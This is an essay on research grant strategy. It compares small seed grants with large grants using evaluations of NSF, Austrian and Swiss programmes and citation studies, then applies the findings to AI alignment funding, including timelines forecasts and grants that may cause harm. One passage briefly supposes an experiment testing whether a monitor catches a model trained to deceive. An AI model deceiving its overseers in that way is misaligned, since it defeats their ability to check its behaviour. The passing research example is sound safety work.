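A funder that can't tell in advance which ideas will work can make many seed grants and see which ideas pass a first test. With $10 million, it can try a hundred ideas at $100,000 each, or ten at $1 million. But an idea that needs five people and two years of computing won't succeed on $100,000, so a funder that makes only small grants may fund a hundred projects and get no results from any of them.

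*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) sets out the usual case for large grants. Small groups may never have enough people for their ideas to build on each other, and some research needs a telescope or database that no small grant could buy. A few scientists also produce far more than the rest, so a funder that spreads its money evenly gives less to the people likely to use it best.

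### Small Grants for Exploratory Research

From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme called Small Grants for Exploratory Research, which let staff approve grants without outside reviewers. A programme officer could at first give up to $200,000 for up to two years. Researchers usually discussed an idea with the officer before sending in a few pages. These talks screened out most unsuitable ideas, and in 2005 officers approved 76 per cent of applications, more than three times the rate for ordinary proposals.

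In *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, Wagner and Alexander (2013) report that the programme made 4,972 grants for $284 million, an average of about $57,000. They surveyed more than 4,000 grantees, and 80 per cent replied. A quarter said they had applied largely because a panel would have found their idea too risky, new, controversial or far from accepted views.

In one case from the early 1990s, a researcher wanted to detect genetic material by passing it through a tiny pore in a membrane. No journal article had yet proposed using such pores to sequence DNA. He and his colleagues used the grant to show that a pore could detect strands of DNA and measure their length, and laboratories now use sequencing machines that work on this principle.

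Wagner and Alexander credit more than 10 per cent of the grants with transformative results, based on citations, interviews and the survey. A National Academies report had suggested about 3 per cent for high-risk research, so they concluded that staff had been too cautious. But they don't use "transformative" consistently. At one point they say these successes created new fields, which would mean that the programme founded about 500. Before the study, they had expected 10 per cent of projects to have significant outcomes and 1 per cent to have spectacular ones, and their result looks much more like the first. They also had no control group, so they couldn't say how many ordinary NSF grants would have met the same standard.

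Judging by the survey, roughly 40 per cent of grantees went on to win a larger, regular grant for work based on their first small one. Regular grants go through outside review, so many ideas that a panel might have rejected at the start were later good enough to pass. Some of these researchers would presumably have won regular grants anyway.

Despite these results, NSF staff hardly used the programme. They could have spent 5 per cent of the agency's budget on it, but a 2001 review found that they spent about 0.6 per cent. Wagner and Alexander suspect that the agency didn't reward staff for taking risks. Small grants also make more work for the officer. With $1 million, she can fund two or three projects that outside reviewers have endorsed, or about 18 small ones that she has to choose and defend herself.

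The NSF replaced the programme with two similar ones, EAGER and RAPID, and its director again urged staff to spend up to 5 per cent of their budgets on them. Lang (2024), in *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation*, found that spending on the two together stayed below 3 per cent even in 2020, when staff made many urgent grants for COVID-19 research. Lang, whose own foundation mostly makes grants under $10,000, wants the agency to appoint officers who make only small grants, so that they can't turn to larger ones instead.

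### Austria's 1000 Ideas

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) opened a seed programme called 1000 Ideas to researchers in every field. Each grant pays up to about €175,000 over two years. Reviewers don't know who the applicants are, and the fund draws some of the winners by lot from the proposals its jury thinks worth funding. By 2025 the programme had funded 107 of 1,135 applications, at an average of about €153,000 each. Project leaders must already have at least a half-time research post, and they can't use the money to hire doctoral students, because a failed project could end the students' careers.

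The fund hired the consultancy Technopolis to evaluate the programme. In *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) surveyed winners and rejected applicants and compared the two groups' publications. They also compared the programme with the fund's standard grants, which run for up to four years.

The evaluators learned little from asking applicants whether their ideas were original. Among winners, 86 per cent strongly agreed that their project was novel or unconventional, as did 84 per cent of rejected applicants.

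The publications are more informative. On average, winners' papers were cited about as much as those of rejected applicants and standard grantees. Vingre and colleagues expected high-risk projects to have more uneven results, so they also measured how widely citations varied, after adjusting for differences between individual researchers. The table gives the standard deviation for each group, which is higher when results are more uneven.

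| Applicants | Funded | Not funded |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 Ideas | 3.01 | 2.97 |
| Standard grants | 2.45 | 2.52 |

The programme probably attracted researchers whose work was already more varied. The difference in unevenness between the two schemes was 0.56 among funded researchers and 0.45 among unfunded ones, so most of the extra unevenness also appeared among people who never received the money. The evaluators argue that the programme itself made results more uneven, because only the difference among funded researchers was statistically significant, but the two differences are similar in size.

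After winning, researchers combined disciplines in unusual ways more often than either comparison group did, which may be an effect of the grants. This fits the programme's purpose, but it was the only clear effect among five measures in the comparison with rejected applicants. Even if the grants had no effect, five independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one "significant" result about 23 per cent of the time.

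In the survey, 56 per cent of winners said their project would not have happened without the grant. Rejected applicants are a useful check on this, because they actually went without it. Of those who replied, only 37 per cent said they would drop the idea. The others planned to reapply or look for money elsewhere, though some will not have found any.

Estimates of follow-on funding vary even more. The fund's monitoring data show €47.5 million, about three euros for every euro it spent. In the survey, 12 winners reported a total of €6.2 million. If the winners who didn't reply had done equally well, the total would be about €10 million, or roughly 60 cents per euro. Vingre and colleagues think the monitoring data include large joint grants that were only partly due to the seed grant. That seems likely, since the data list only 22 awards, averaging over €2 million each. None of these totals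 excludes money the same researchers would have raised without the programme.

Vingre and colleagues treat failure as a sign that the programme takes real risks, and they report that 21 per cent of winners had experienced it. Excluding the 45 per cent who said their project was still running, the failure rate was about 38 per cent, closer to what one would expect from high-risk research. Failure meant that the original approach or hypothesis hadn't worked, and many researchers changed course and found something else. One called the project "a learning success but not a publishing success". When asked whether projects had produced valuable insights even if the first idea failed, nobody disagreed. Researchers do learn from failures, but a funder can't use answers like these to decide which projects deserve more money.

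FWF has said it will keep the programme separate and, if its 2027–2029 budget allows, ask grantees specific questions about obstacles, negative findings and changes of course. It also wants to make it easier for successful projects to continue under its other programmes. Vingre and colleagues considered making seed grants the first stage of the standard ones, but advised against it because reviewers might start choosing proposals that looked likely to become conventional projects.

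### Switzerland's Spark

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) launched Spark in 2019 to fund unconventional projects. According to SNSF's *Evaluation form and guidelines*, applicants in 2025 could request up to 100,000 francs and normally had to finish within a year. As in Austria, reviewers didn't know the applicants' names.

In that round, 836 applicants asked for a total of 80 million francs, according to SNSF's *Spark 2025*. The average request was about 96,000 francs, so most applicants must have asked for nearly the maximum. The size of a Spark grant therefore depended more on the foundation's limit than on what each project needed. The foundation funded 112 projects, or 13 per cent, with just under 11 million francs. A year earlier it had funded 157 of 557, or 28 per cent, according to SNSF's *Spark 2024*.

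*Evaluation of the Spark pilot* (Langfeldt, Ingeborgrud and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the first two rounds. According to the summary in SNSF's *Spark has found its niche*, applicants and reviewers strongly supported the scheme, and it had worked as intended. So Spark was popular and ran smoothly, but the projects were too recent for anyone to know what they had achieved.

The budget has varied widely. Extra money let the foundation fund 284 projects in 2019, but it funded only 103 the next year. It now plans no new rounds until at least the end of 2027, because the Swiss government intends to cut the foundation's budget by 10 per cent in 2027 and 11 per cent in 2028. A funder short of money can save quickly by closing a scheme of one-year grants, since few existing grants remain to be paid. A researcher whose seed project succeeds may therefore find that no second grant is available.

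### Why small grants look so productive

Studies of ordinary science mostly find that small grants produce more per dollar. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, followed 374 Canadian researchers in biology and chemistry. They modelled the relationship between a researcher's scientific impact and funding as:

*impact = a × funding^b*

If *b* is 1, doubling a grant doubles its impact. If *b* is 0.5, doubling the grant raises impact by only 41 per cent, and the funder would do better to support a second researcher. Most of the estimates of *b* were below 1. Two researchers with average grants together produced 20 per cent more highly cited papers than one researcher with a grant twice that size. The pair's best paper also tended to be cited more than the single researcher's best.

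The largest such study, *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino, 2023), covers 182,810 Japanese grants in medicine and the life sciences. It measures how often grantees' papers used subject terms that were spreading unusually fast. Researchers with larger grants used more of these terms, but grants under 5 million yen (roughly $45,000 at the time) produced the most per yen. The same was true of terms that became at least ten times as common over the next decade, some of them linked to Nobel Prizes.

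But Ohniwa and colleagues counted everything a researcher published in the six years after a grant began, including what the researcher would have published anyway, and divided it by the size of the grant. A professor might write ten papers without a grant, ten with $40,000 and fifteen with $400,000. The small grant would score almost seven times as high as the large one on papers per dollar, even though only the large one led to more papers.

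They also counted only papers by lead researchers, which may undercount the output of large grants because these often pay for several teams. Fortin and Currie's main comparison also includes work paid for by other funders. However, they found that researchers whose grants grew did not become more productive, and earlier output can't explain that. So the case for small grants looks sound for professors who already have a salary and a laboratory, but the figures probably overstate it.

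Papers per dollar is an especially poor measure for speculative work. By that measure, a hundred modest papers count for more than one that opens a field, and the results of a $45,000 grant can't include a test of an idea that needs $1 million.

More sophisticated measures can also mislead. A well-known 2019 study found that small teams produced more disruptive science, meaning papers that later researchers cite without also citing the work they built on. The study scored each paper as:

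*disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)*

*A* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *C* the number that cite only its references. A paper with fifty references gives later authors many more chances to cite one of them than a paper with five does, so its score tends to be lower even if its discovery is just as radical. Large teams cite more references. When Huang and Xie's *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) removed references at random until large teams' lists were as short as single authors', large teams' papers came out as more disruptive. Papers that won Nobel Prizes also had 6.5 authors on average, against 2.2 for comparable papers. A large team doesn't always have a large grant, so this doesn't prove that large grants are better value, but it removes a popular argument for small ones.

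### How to spend $10 million

Suppose a funder has $10 million and a large pile of ideas that look equally good. If somebody spent $1 million on each, 4 per cent would turn out to be hits. The funder could make ten large grants straight away:

*10 × 4% = 0.4 hits*

Or it could spend $5 million on fifty seeds of $100,000 and keep the other $5 million for five follow-up grants of $1 million:

*50 × 4% = 2 hits among the seeds*

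Staging the money like this beats making ten large grants if the follow-up grants reach more than 20 per cent of the 2 expected hits, because ten large grants would produce 0.4. If the seeds reveal nothing about which projects will succeed, the funder is choosing five of the fifty at random. It can then expect to reach only 10 per cent of the hits, or 0.2, half what ten large grants would produce, because it has spent half its money on seeds. If the seeds identify the hits perfectly, it gets both.

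Real seed results fall somewhere in between. Some hits will look disappointing after a year, and some duds will look promising. The table shows how many hits the funder can expect if it picks five projects at random from those that look promising.

| Hits that look promising | Duds that look promising | Promising projects | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 20% | 11 | 0.7 |
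| 60% | 30% | 16 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 | 0.2 |

So staging is worthwhile when a hit is more than about twice as likely as a dud to look promising. None of the three seed programmes measured that ratio. In the American one, about 40 per cent of grantees later received a regular grant, four times the share in this example. A funder that made follow-up grants at that rate would miss few hits but would need $20 million for them.

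Seed grants are less valuable when reviewers are good at picking ideas. Suppose they can identify ten ideas with an 8 per cent chance of success each, and the next forty have a 4 per cent chance each. Ten large grants would produce an average of 0.8 hits. Seed grants to all fifty would include an average of 2.4 potential hits, but follow-up grants would have to reach more than a third of those to do better.

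### When a seed reveals nothing

If an idea can't show results within a year, as with a new mathematical theory, the funder learns almost nothing about it from a seed grant, and the last row of the table applies.

The funder does even worse if quick ideas compete with slow ones. Suppose only 10 per cent of the hits look promising after a year, because they need longer, while 30 per cent of the duds produce a neat early result. The funder can then expect about 0.07 hits, and choosing at random from the fifty would give it three times as many.

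Experiments can have the same problem if the seed is too small. In Austria, some researchers spent the whole grant getting an unfamiliar method to work, and collected data they had no time to analyse. Vingre and colleagues suggest letting such projects run six to twelve months longer without more money, which would help people whose salaries come from elsewhere. A funder could also make the seeds larger, but could then afford fewer. Twenty-five seeds of $200,000 would produce only one hit on average, so the funder would need a 40 per cent chance of giving that hit a follow-up grant, instead of 20 per cent.

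### Grant sizes in alignment

Alignment grants already range from a few thousand dollars to Resolution's $160 million. The right size depends partly on whether the work needs computing.

Rob Long's recent grant of $7,200 for five weeks works out at about $75,000 a year, and one AI safety fellowship allows up to $15,000 a month for computing. At those rates, a four-month experiment by one person would cost roughly $25,000 in pay and up to $60,000 in computing, which is close to the $100,000 seed in the example. Many experiments on existing models, such as testing whether a monitoring method catches a model trained to deceive, give an answer within that time, so staging suits them well.

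Four months of a theorist's work would cost only $25,000 but would reveal very little. Theory is also cheap to fund properly. At $150,000 a year, twice Long's rate, three years would cost $450,000, so a funder with $10 million could support 22 theorists without a seed stage. If 4 per cent of their ideas were hits, it could expect about 0.9 hits, more than twice as many as from ten grants of $1 million. So a funder should be most willing to skip the seed stage where the work is slow and needs little computing.

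Large first grants make more sense when an idea needs a whole team, or a model big enough to show behaviour that smaller models don't. They can also save time. A one-year seed grant followed by a five-month wait for the next decision delays the main work by 17 months, which is a long time for funders who share Coefficient Giving's view of how soon AI could transform the world.

Small grants also take more of the reviewers' time per dollar awarded. Evaluating an application costs about the same whether it asks for $50,000 or $1 million. Suppose a proper evaluation takes ten hours of expert time at $100 an hour, and one application in ten succeeds. The funder then spends $10,000 on evaluation for each grant it makes. That adds 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 million grant, 10 per cent to the cost of a $100,000 grant and 100 per cent to the cost of a $10,000 grant. Fortin and Currie cite a suggestion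 that, given the cost of review, agencies might save money by giving every qualified researcher a basic grant.

In alignment, finding people to evaluate applications is harder than paying them. If Coefficient Giving put $100 million a year into seed grants of $100,000, it would make 1,000 grants from 10,000 applications. At ten hours each, reading the applications would take about 50 people working full-time, and only a few dozen people in the field make grants. If the grants averaged about £450,000, as they do in the UK's Alignment Project, giving away the same amount would take about eight people.

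The American programme avoided this by having researchers talk to an officer first. It received only about 1.3 applications per grant, compared with 7.5 in Spark's last round and nearly 11 in Austria. The conversations took time too, but a specialist can often tell within half an hour that an idea isn't suitable, which saves the researcher from writing a proposal. Regrantors work similarly.

Different funders could also handle the two stages, as Manifund's regrantors and larger funders did for Timaeus. But a regrantor who makes only seed grants relies on the taste of whoever funds the follow-ups. If the large funders prefer applied work, a promising theory may get a seed grant and nothing more. A small funder that backs unpopular ideas should therefore set aside money for follow-ups before it makes its first seed grant.

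## How long must a funder wait before judging a grant?

A funder that holds money back for follow-up grants has to decide when to judge the first ones. Scientists can take a decade to recognise an unusual idea, but many alignment funders think they have only a few years before AI becomes too capable for slow research to help.

### How slowly scientists recognise new ideas

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tracked citations to 661,643 papers from 2001 over 15 years. They treated a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper, going back to 1980, had cited together. Some combinations are stranger than others, so they also scored how similar the two journals were, from 0 to 1, by looking at which other journals papers tended to cite alongside each of them:

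*novelty = the sum of (1 − similarity) over all new pairs*

One example from Wang and colleagues is a paper by the Howard Hughes investigator Peter Klein and colleagues on how the epilepsy drug valproic acid works. It cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, and the paper's score of 6.89 put it among the most novel 1 per cent in its field, a group Wang's team calls highly novel. About another tenth of all papers had at least one new pair, and the team calls these moderately novel.

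After 15 years, highly novel papers had 57 per cent higher odds of being among the most-cited 1 per cent in their field than comparable non-novel papers. They were also more likely to be in the least-cited tenth. But when Wang and colleagues counted less than three years of citations, highly novel papers were less likely than non-novel ones to reach the top 1 per cent, and they moved ahead only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers lagged for the first few years and took at least nine to move ahead.

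The long-run advantage of highly novel papers came from other fields. In their own field, they did worse than ordinary papers for seven years and never did significantly better. A funder that asks only the grantee's closest colleagues may therefore miss a success even if it waits.

These periods start at publication. If a project takes 18 months to produce a paper, a review two years after the grant can cover only six months of citations. The funder would have to wait five and a half years after making the grant for highly novel papers to move ahead, and more than ten for moderately novel ones.

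Even after a long wait, a funder couldn't learn much from one paper. If an ordinary paper has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the top 1 per cent by citations, a highly novel one has about a 1.6 per cent chance. A funder can use long-run citations to compare large groups of grants, but not to judge whether a particular strange project was a good bet.

An unusual reference list is only a rough sign of an unusual idea. To exclude trivial combinations, Wang and colleagues ignored new pairs that no other paper used within the next three years. This probably removed some ideas that everyone overlooked at first, so the most neglected ideas may take even longer to gain recognition than these figures suggest.

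Physics shows a similar pattern. In *Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 733,648 records and found that 59 per cent of the papers with the longest delays in recognition were novel, compared with 38 per cent of those that were recognised at once. They conclude that most high-impact research faces a delay, but they found a significant delay for only a third of highly cited papers.

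### Papers that nobody noticed for decades

A few papers wait much longer. Researchers who study citations call them sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, then measured how far the actual count fell below the line:

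*B = the sum, over all years up to the peak, of (line − citations) ÷ citations*

In years with no citations, they divided by 1. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. A paper with no citations in its first ten calendar years and ten citations in the eleventh scores 45.

The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper on how substances stick to surfaces. Its citations rose sharply in 2002. Citations of a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide rose sharply in 2007, after physicists became interested in graphene. The same happened in 1994 to the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, which led to the tests of entanglement that FQxI later helped to fund. About 80 per cent of the top thousand papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields.

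Ke and colleagues conclude that sleeping beauties are "not exceptional", but Glänzel and Garfield (2004) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*. Among 450,000 papers from 1980, they found only 60 that other scientists rarely cited for five years and then cited heavily over the next 15. They think nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

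The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Ke and colleagues mean that scores vary smoothly, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. But a score of 33 puts a paper in their top 1 per cent, so even the invented paper with a score of 45 would be unusual. Delays of a few years are common among novel papers, but delays of decades are rare. Glänzel and Garfield's 60 papers would be one in 75 even of the most-cited 1 per cent of papers from 1980, a group of about 4,500.

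Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports that the longer a paper has gone almost without citations, the less likely it is ever to take off, so a funder shouldn't defend an unsuccessful grant by pointing to Einstein. Some late successes may also be luck. *A mathematical theory of citing* describes a simulation in which scientists partly copy their references at random, and it too produces papers that take off after long neglect.

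### What a two-year review rewards

Suppose a funder makes 100 conventional grants and 100 novel ones. Ten of the conventional projects and 16 of the novel ones eventually lead to important results, roughly the ratio Wang and colleagues found for top-cited papers. After two years, reviewers can see six of the conventional successes but only three of the novel ones.

The reviewers will conclude that conventional grants work twice as well. If the funder moves all its money to conventional grants, it will lose six important results for every hundred grants it moves. The reviewers can make this mistake even if they judged every project's progress so far correctly, because they counted results before most of the novel projects had finished.

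### Why alignment funders may not be able to wait

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecast dates for advanced AI much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

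Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR thinks Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect was below 4 per cent in even Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive forecast. They published in a hurry, warned of possible errors and could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong.

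Mowshowitz (2026) is less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50 per cent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would leave, but also if it fails when the crucial events come later.

Forecasts of AI progress have changed a lot. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, one forecaster's median date for AI that outperforms top experts moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. They later revised that figure to 75 per cent. By November the group thought that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These findings don't contradict each other,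 because they measure different things. But a funder that set its evaluation horizon by the latest forecast would have had to change it several times in two years.

### What an early lesson is worth

A funder reviews old grants partly to choose better new ones, which helps only if there is still time for the new research to matter. Suppose the chance that it will still matter falls by 20 per cent a year:

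*lesson learned after two years: 0.8² = 64 per cent of its value*

*lesson learned after seven years: 0.8⁷ = 21 per cent of its value*

The same lesson is worth three times as much after two years as after seven. The early review will usually be less reliable, but at this rate it is still the better choice if it is at least a third as informative as the late one. The threshold depends heavily on the rate:

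| Yearly fall | Value left after 2 years | Value left after 7 years | How informative the early review must be, relative to the late one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 70% | 77% |
| 20% | 64% | 21% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% | 1% | 3% |

A funder expecting superhuman AI researchers next year might choose the bottom row and accept almost any early evidence. But no rate can justify relying on a review that gives the wrong answer. In the example with 200 grants, the less successful kind of project looked better at the two-year review, so a funder who relied on that review would only have more time to act on the wrong conclusion.

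Uncertainty about how fast a review loses value strengthens the case for late reviews. If a funder thinks yearly rates of 5 per cent and 50 per cent are equally likely, the expected value left after seven years is halfway between 70 and 1 per cent, or about 35 per cent. Using the average rate of 27.5 per cent would give only 11 per cent. The expected value is higher because a late review keeps most of its value if AI develops slowly, even though it is nearly worthless if AI develops quickly. A funder that is unsure should therefore act on early evidence while keeping the records it would need for a later review.

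### What a funder can measure, and when

After six months, a funder can mainly check whether the work is going to plan. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants for AI safety, asks grantees for a progress report every six months, according to its staff's comments on *Review of past grants*, an online critique of the fund. These reports can reveal that a grantee has stopped working or spent the money on something else.

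Judging a grant by whether the researcher completed the original plan can make someone who drops a bad idea look worse than someone who persists with it. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team automating reviews of drug trials had made its method about ten million times faster and shown it to US and European regulators before switching to AI safety. Someone checking only the original plan would have recorded an abandoned project. Applicants can also game this measure by promising work they have nearly finished.

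After two years, there is usually finished work for experts to read. The experts should not know which projects received grants, and some should come from schools of thought that disagree with the grantee's. Their judgment is still a weak guide where they share a blind spot, and good writing can make thin results look better. They should give credit for a failure only if they can say what it taught other researchers. The Austrian evaluators asked less than this of failed projects.

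Use by other researchers is harder to fake than praise, because they have to spend their own time running a tool or extending a method. But judging grants by use favours tools over theories, and some of that use may come from the grantee's friends. Audience figures are even weaker evidence. *Universal Paperclips*, a game about an AI that makes paperclips, attracted over 450,000 players in 11 days. One commenter on *Review of past grants* couldn't trace any lasting effect on AI safety, while another knew several people who had learned about the subject from the game.

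Follow-on funding often arrives within two or three years, but it measures what other funders think. Manifund's 53-fold return on Timaeus, for instance, was based on money raised, not discoveries. Applicants can improve their chances of getting follow-on funding by moving towards what large funders like, and funders may copy one another.

A funder needs about five years to see where its grantees' careers have gone. It can then check whether they still work on alignment and whether they lead or train others. But able people tend to get good jobs even without a grant, so a funder can improve its record by picking people who were about to succeed. Alignment researchers also disagree about whether a job at an AI company should count as a success.

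Citations become more useful after five years or more, if the funder compares papers from the same year and field. Researchers can still inflate citation counts by citing friends, and the counts don't measure other kinds of use. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) measured delayed recognition in patents and in papers for 852,919 biomedical articles. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.09, so papers that scientists noticed late were hardly more likely than others to be noticed late by inventors. An alignment method that AI companies adopt without publishing anything might likewise attract few citations.

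### A look back at 23 grants

The most systematic public review of small alignment grants is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). It examines grants from two of the Long-Term Future Fund's rounds, at least two years after the fund made them. The fund awarded most of this money in spring 2019, when it gave 21 grantees a total of $875,150 (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019).

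Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and two forums where AI safety researchers often publish, and mostly did not contact them. He aimed to get 80 per cent of the value of a full evaluation in 20 per cent of the time. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 by how they had turned out:

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
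| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40 per cent, but 11 of the 23 grants (48 per cent) are in the top two categories, and they received 41 per cent of the money. If all six grants with little information also succeeded, the rate would be 74 per cent. This is possible because when Sempere followed up on some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing, he found work that was unpublished or hard to locate. Those six grants also received over a third of the money, more than any other category.

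The categories depend on what somebody had expected, and the fund had not always written those expectations down clearly. They also don't measure the size of a success. If one of the top six grants had started a new field and the others had achieved a little more than planned, the table would look the same. A funder that makes risky grants in the hope of rare large successes therefore can't tell from the table whether the grants were worth making.

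Sempere published only two of his individual assessments. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $39,000, and his average views per video grew from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this better than expected but noted that the videos' value depends on whether they produce researchers or donors, or change society more broadly. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000, and Sempere judged it as successful as expected, relying largely on what its organiser told him. He kept the rest private because a bad public rating could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and because some of his ratings might be wrong.

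Like Scott Alexander, Sempere found that people who had already done similar work tended to succeed. He didn't look at rejected applicants, so he couldn't say what difference the grants had made.

The fund has since grown from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. Its managers mostly worked part-time, however, and it does not appear to have published a similar review of the later grants. One of its members wrote in the comments on *Review of past grants* that better public reviews would be one of his top priorities if he had more time.

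In 2022, a fund granted $100,000 for a video game about how to design an AI that people can switch off. Almost two years later, the developer seemed to have produced little. The grant's main evaluator said he probably wouldn't make it again, partly because money had been unusually plentiful in 2022. The fund had not tied its payments to progress. He warned that agreeing on clear criteria for each instalment could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application.

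Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published a review of its own alignment grants comparable to its 2017 review of the Future of Life Institute's. It has made many more grants than Sempere could study, so a review of even just the older ones would give other funders much more to learn from.

### Learning sooner from old and new grants

A funder can test its early reviews without waiting years for new grants to mature. The grants that Sempere studied are now more than seven years old, and the Future of Life Institute's are about eleven. New judges who don't know the early ratings could rate what became of each project, and the funder could check whether the early ratings predicted the new ones. The two sets contain 60 grants in total, too few to reliably detect a weak correlation. The usable number would be smaller, because Sempere had little information on six grants and the 2017 review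 did not rate every project in detail. But even a rough answer would help a funder decide how much to trust a two-year review.

For new grants, evaluators could record predictions before they pay. A useful prediction has a date and a clear outcome, such as a 70 per cent chance that another team will use the grantee's tool within two years. The funder can score it as:

*(forecast − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. This forecast would score 0.09 if the team used the tool and 0.49 if it didn't. An evaluator who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25 every time.

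The method suits fairly common events. If one grant in a hundred leads to a major discovery, an evaluator who gives every grant a 1 per cent chance will score about 0.01, which looks excellent but shows no skill. For rare successes, a commenter on *Review of past grants* suggested that funders label long-shot grants in advance. That would stop them from applying the label only after a grant had failed. Funders could then report separately on the long shots as a group, including their total cost.

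Sempere's method would also work for rejected applicants, since it needs little more than a search engine. One reviewer could look up both groups without knowing who had received a grant. Unpublished work would be hard to find, and grantees might publish more simply because their funder expected it. The reviewer should therefore also contact a random sample from each group. Another commenter proposed sending everyone a short form about their progress and checking some of the answers at random.

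Commenters suggested spending 2 to 8 per cent of a fund's budget on evaluation. For a fund that gives away $1 million a year, 2 per cent over three years is $60,000, which one commenter thought would pay a capable reviewer for four to six months.

Prizes for past work, such as Max Harms's prize for corrigibility research, let a funder reward research after its value has become clearer. The promise of a prize in five years is less useful to someone who expects AI to transform the world before then. But the judges' choices can show a funder what it missed. If it had rejected applications from several of the winners, it could reread them to see why.

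## Does evidence from basic science carry over to alignment?

Funders have tested these methods mostly in medicine, physics and biology, where a failed project usually wastes only the grant money. FQxI spent about $154,000 on Garrett Lisi's theory of particles and forces, and nobody was worse off when it failed. But an alignment grant can do harm, and the few people who award such grants disagree about which ones do. AI systems have also begun to do some of the work these grants pay for.

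### Grants that make things worse

A method that makes an AI model more reliable usually makes it more useful too, so alignment research can speed up the development of dangerous systems. Alignment research can also make misuse easier, since a model that reliably obeys its user will also obey a malicious user. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods could serve censors. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of how people could misuse the method, and a funder could ask applicants for the same. Neither paper argues that alignment research should stop.

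The best-known disputed grant went to OpenAI in 2017, when it was a nonprofit that mostly worked on advancing AI. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave it $30 million over three years and expected the main benefit to come from the partnership. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety work. Critics think the money helped start a race. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had looked through old messages and talked to Karnofsky thought OpenAI would certainly have existed anyway, but would probably have had to raise more money sooner. Another commenter wondered whether it would then have achieved enough to win $1 billion from Microsoft. Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review after three years but does not appear to have published one.

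*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) suggests that funders pay only for safety work whose results correlate weakly with general capability. If a model's score on a safety measure mostly reflects its general capability, research that raises the score may just be making models more capable. This test would catch some capabilities research relabelled as safety work, but funders have to decide before there are any results to correlate, and a useful technique can spread to other developers without affecting any benchmark.

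### Twenty people who can each say yes

Harmful grants become more likely when many people can approve them independently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how the most optimistic member of a well-meaning group ends up deciding for everyone. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, in 1859, who thought that a few would do little harm. If each of *N* judges independently has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one of them will is:

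*1 − (1 − p)^N*

If each of twenty judges has a 5 per cent chance of approving a bad project, the chance that at least one of them approves it is 64 per cent. A funder can reduce this risk by requiring more than one approval. The table assumes that all twenty judges consider each project and that each judge has a 20 per cent chance of recognising a good one.

| Approvals needed | Harmful project gets funded | Good project gets funded |
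|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 93% |
| 3 | 8% | 79% |

Requiring a second signature removes more than half the risk and loses only about 6 per cent of the good projects. In practice, few regrantors see any one proposal, so fewer projects, good or risky, would get through. If the judges tend to miss the same problems, the second signature adds little protection.

The possibility of harm also changes the earlier comparison, in which five separate budgets paid for about 6 more good projects and 20 more bad ones than a committee did. If a tenth of the bad projects do harm, the separate budgets add about two harmful projects. The extra projects then do more harm than good overall if a harmful project does more than about three times as much damage as a good one does good.

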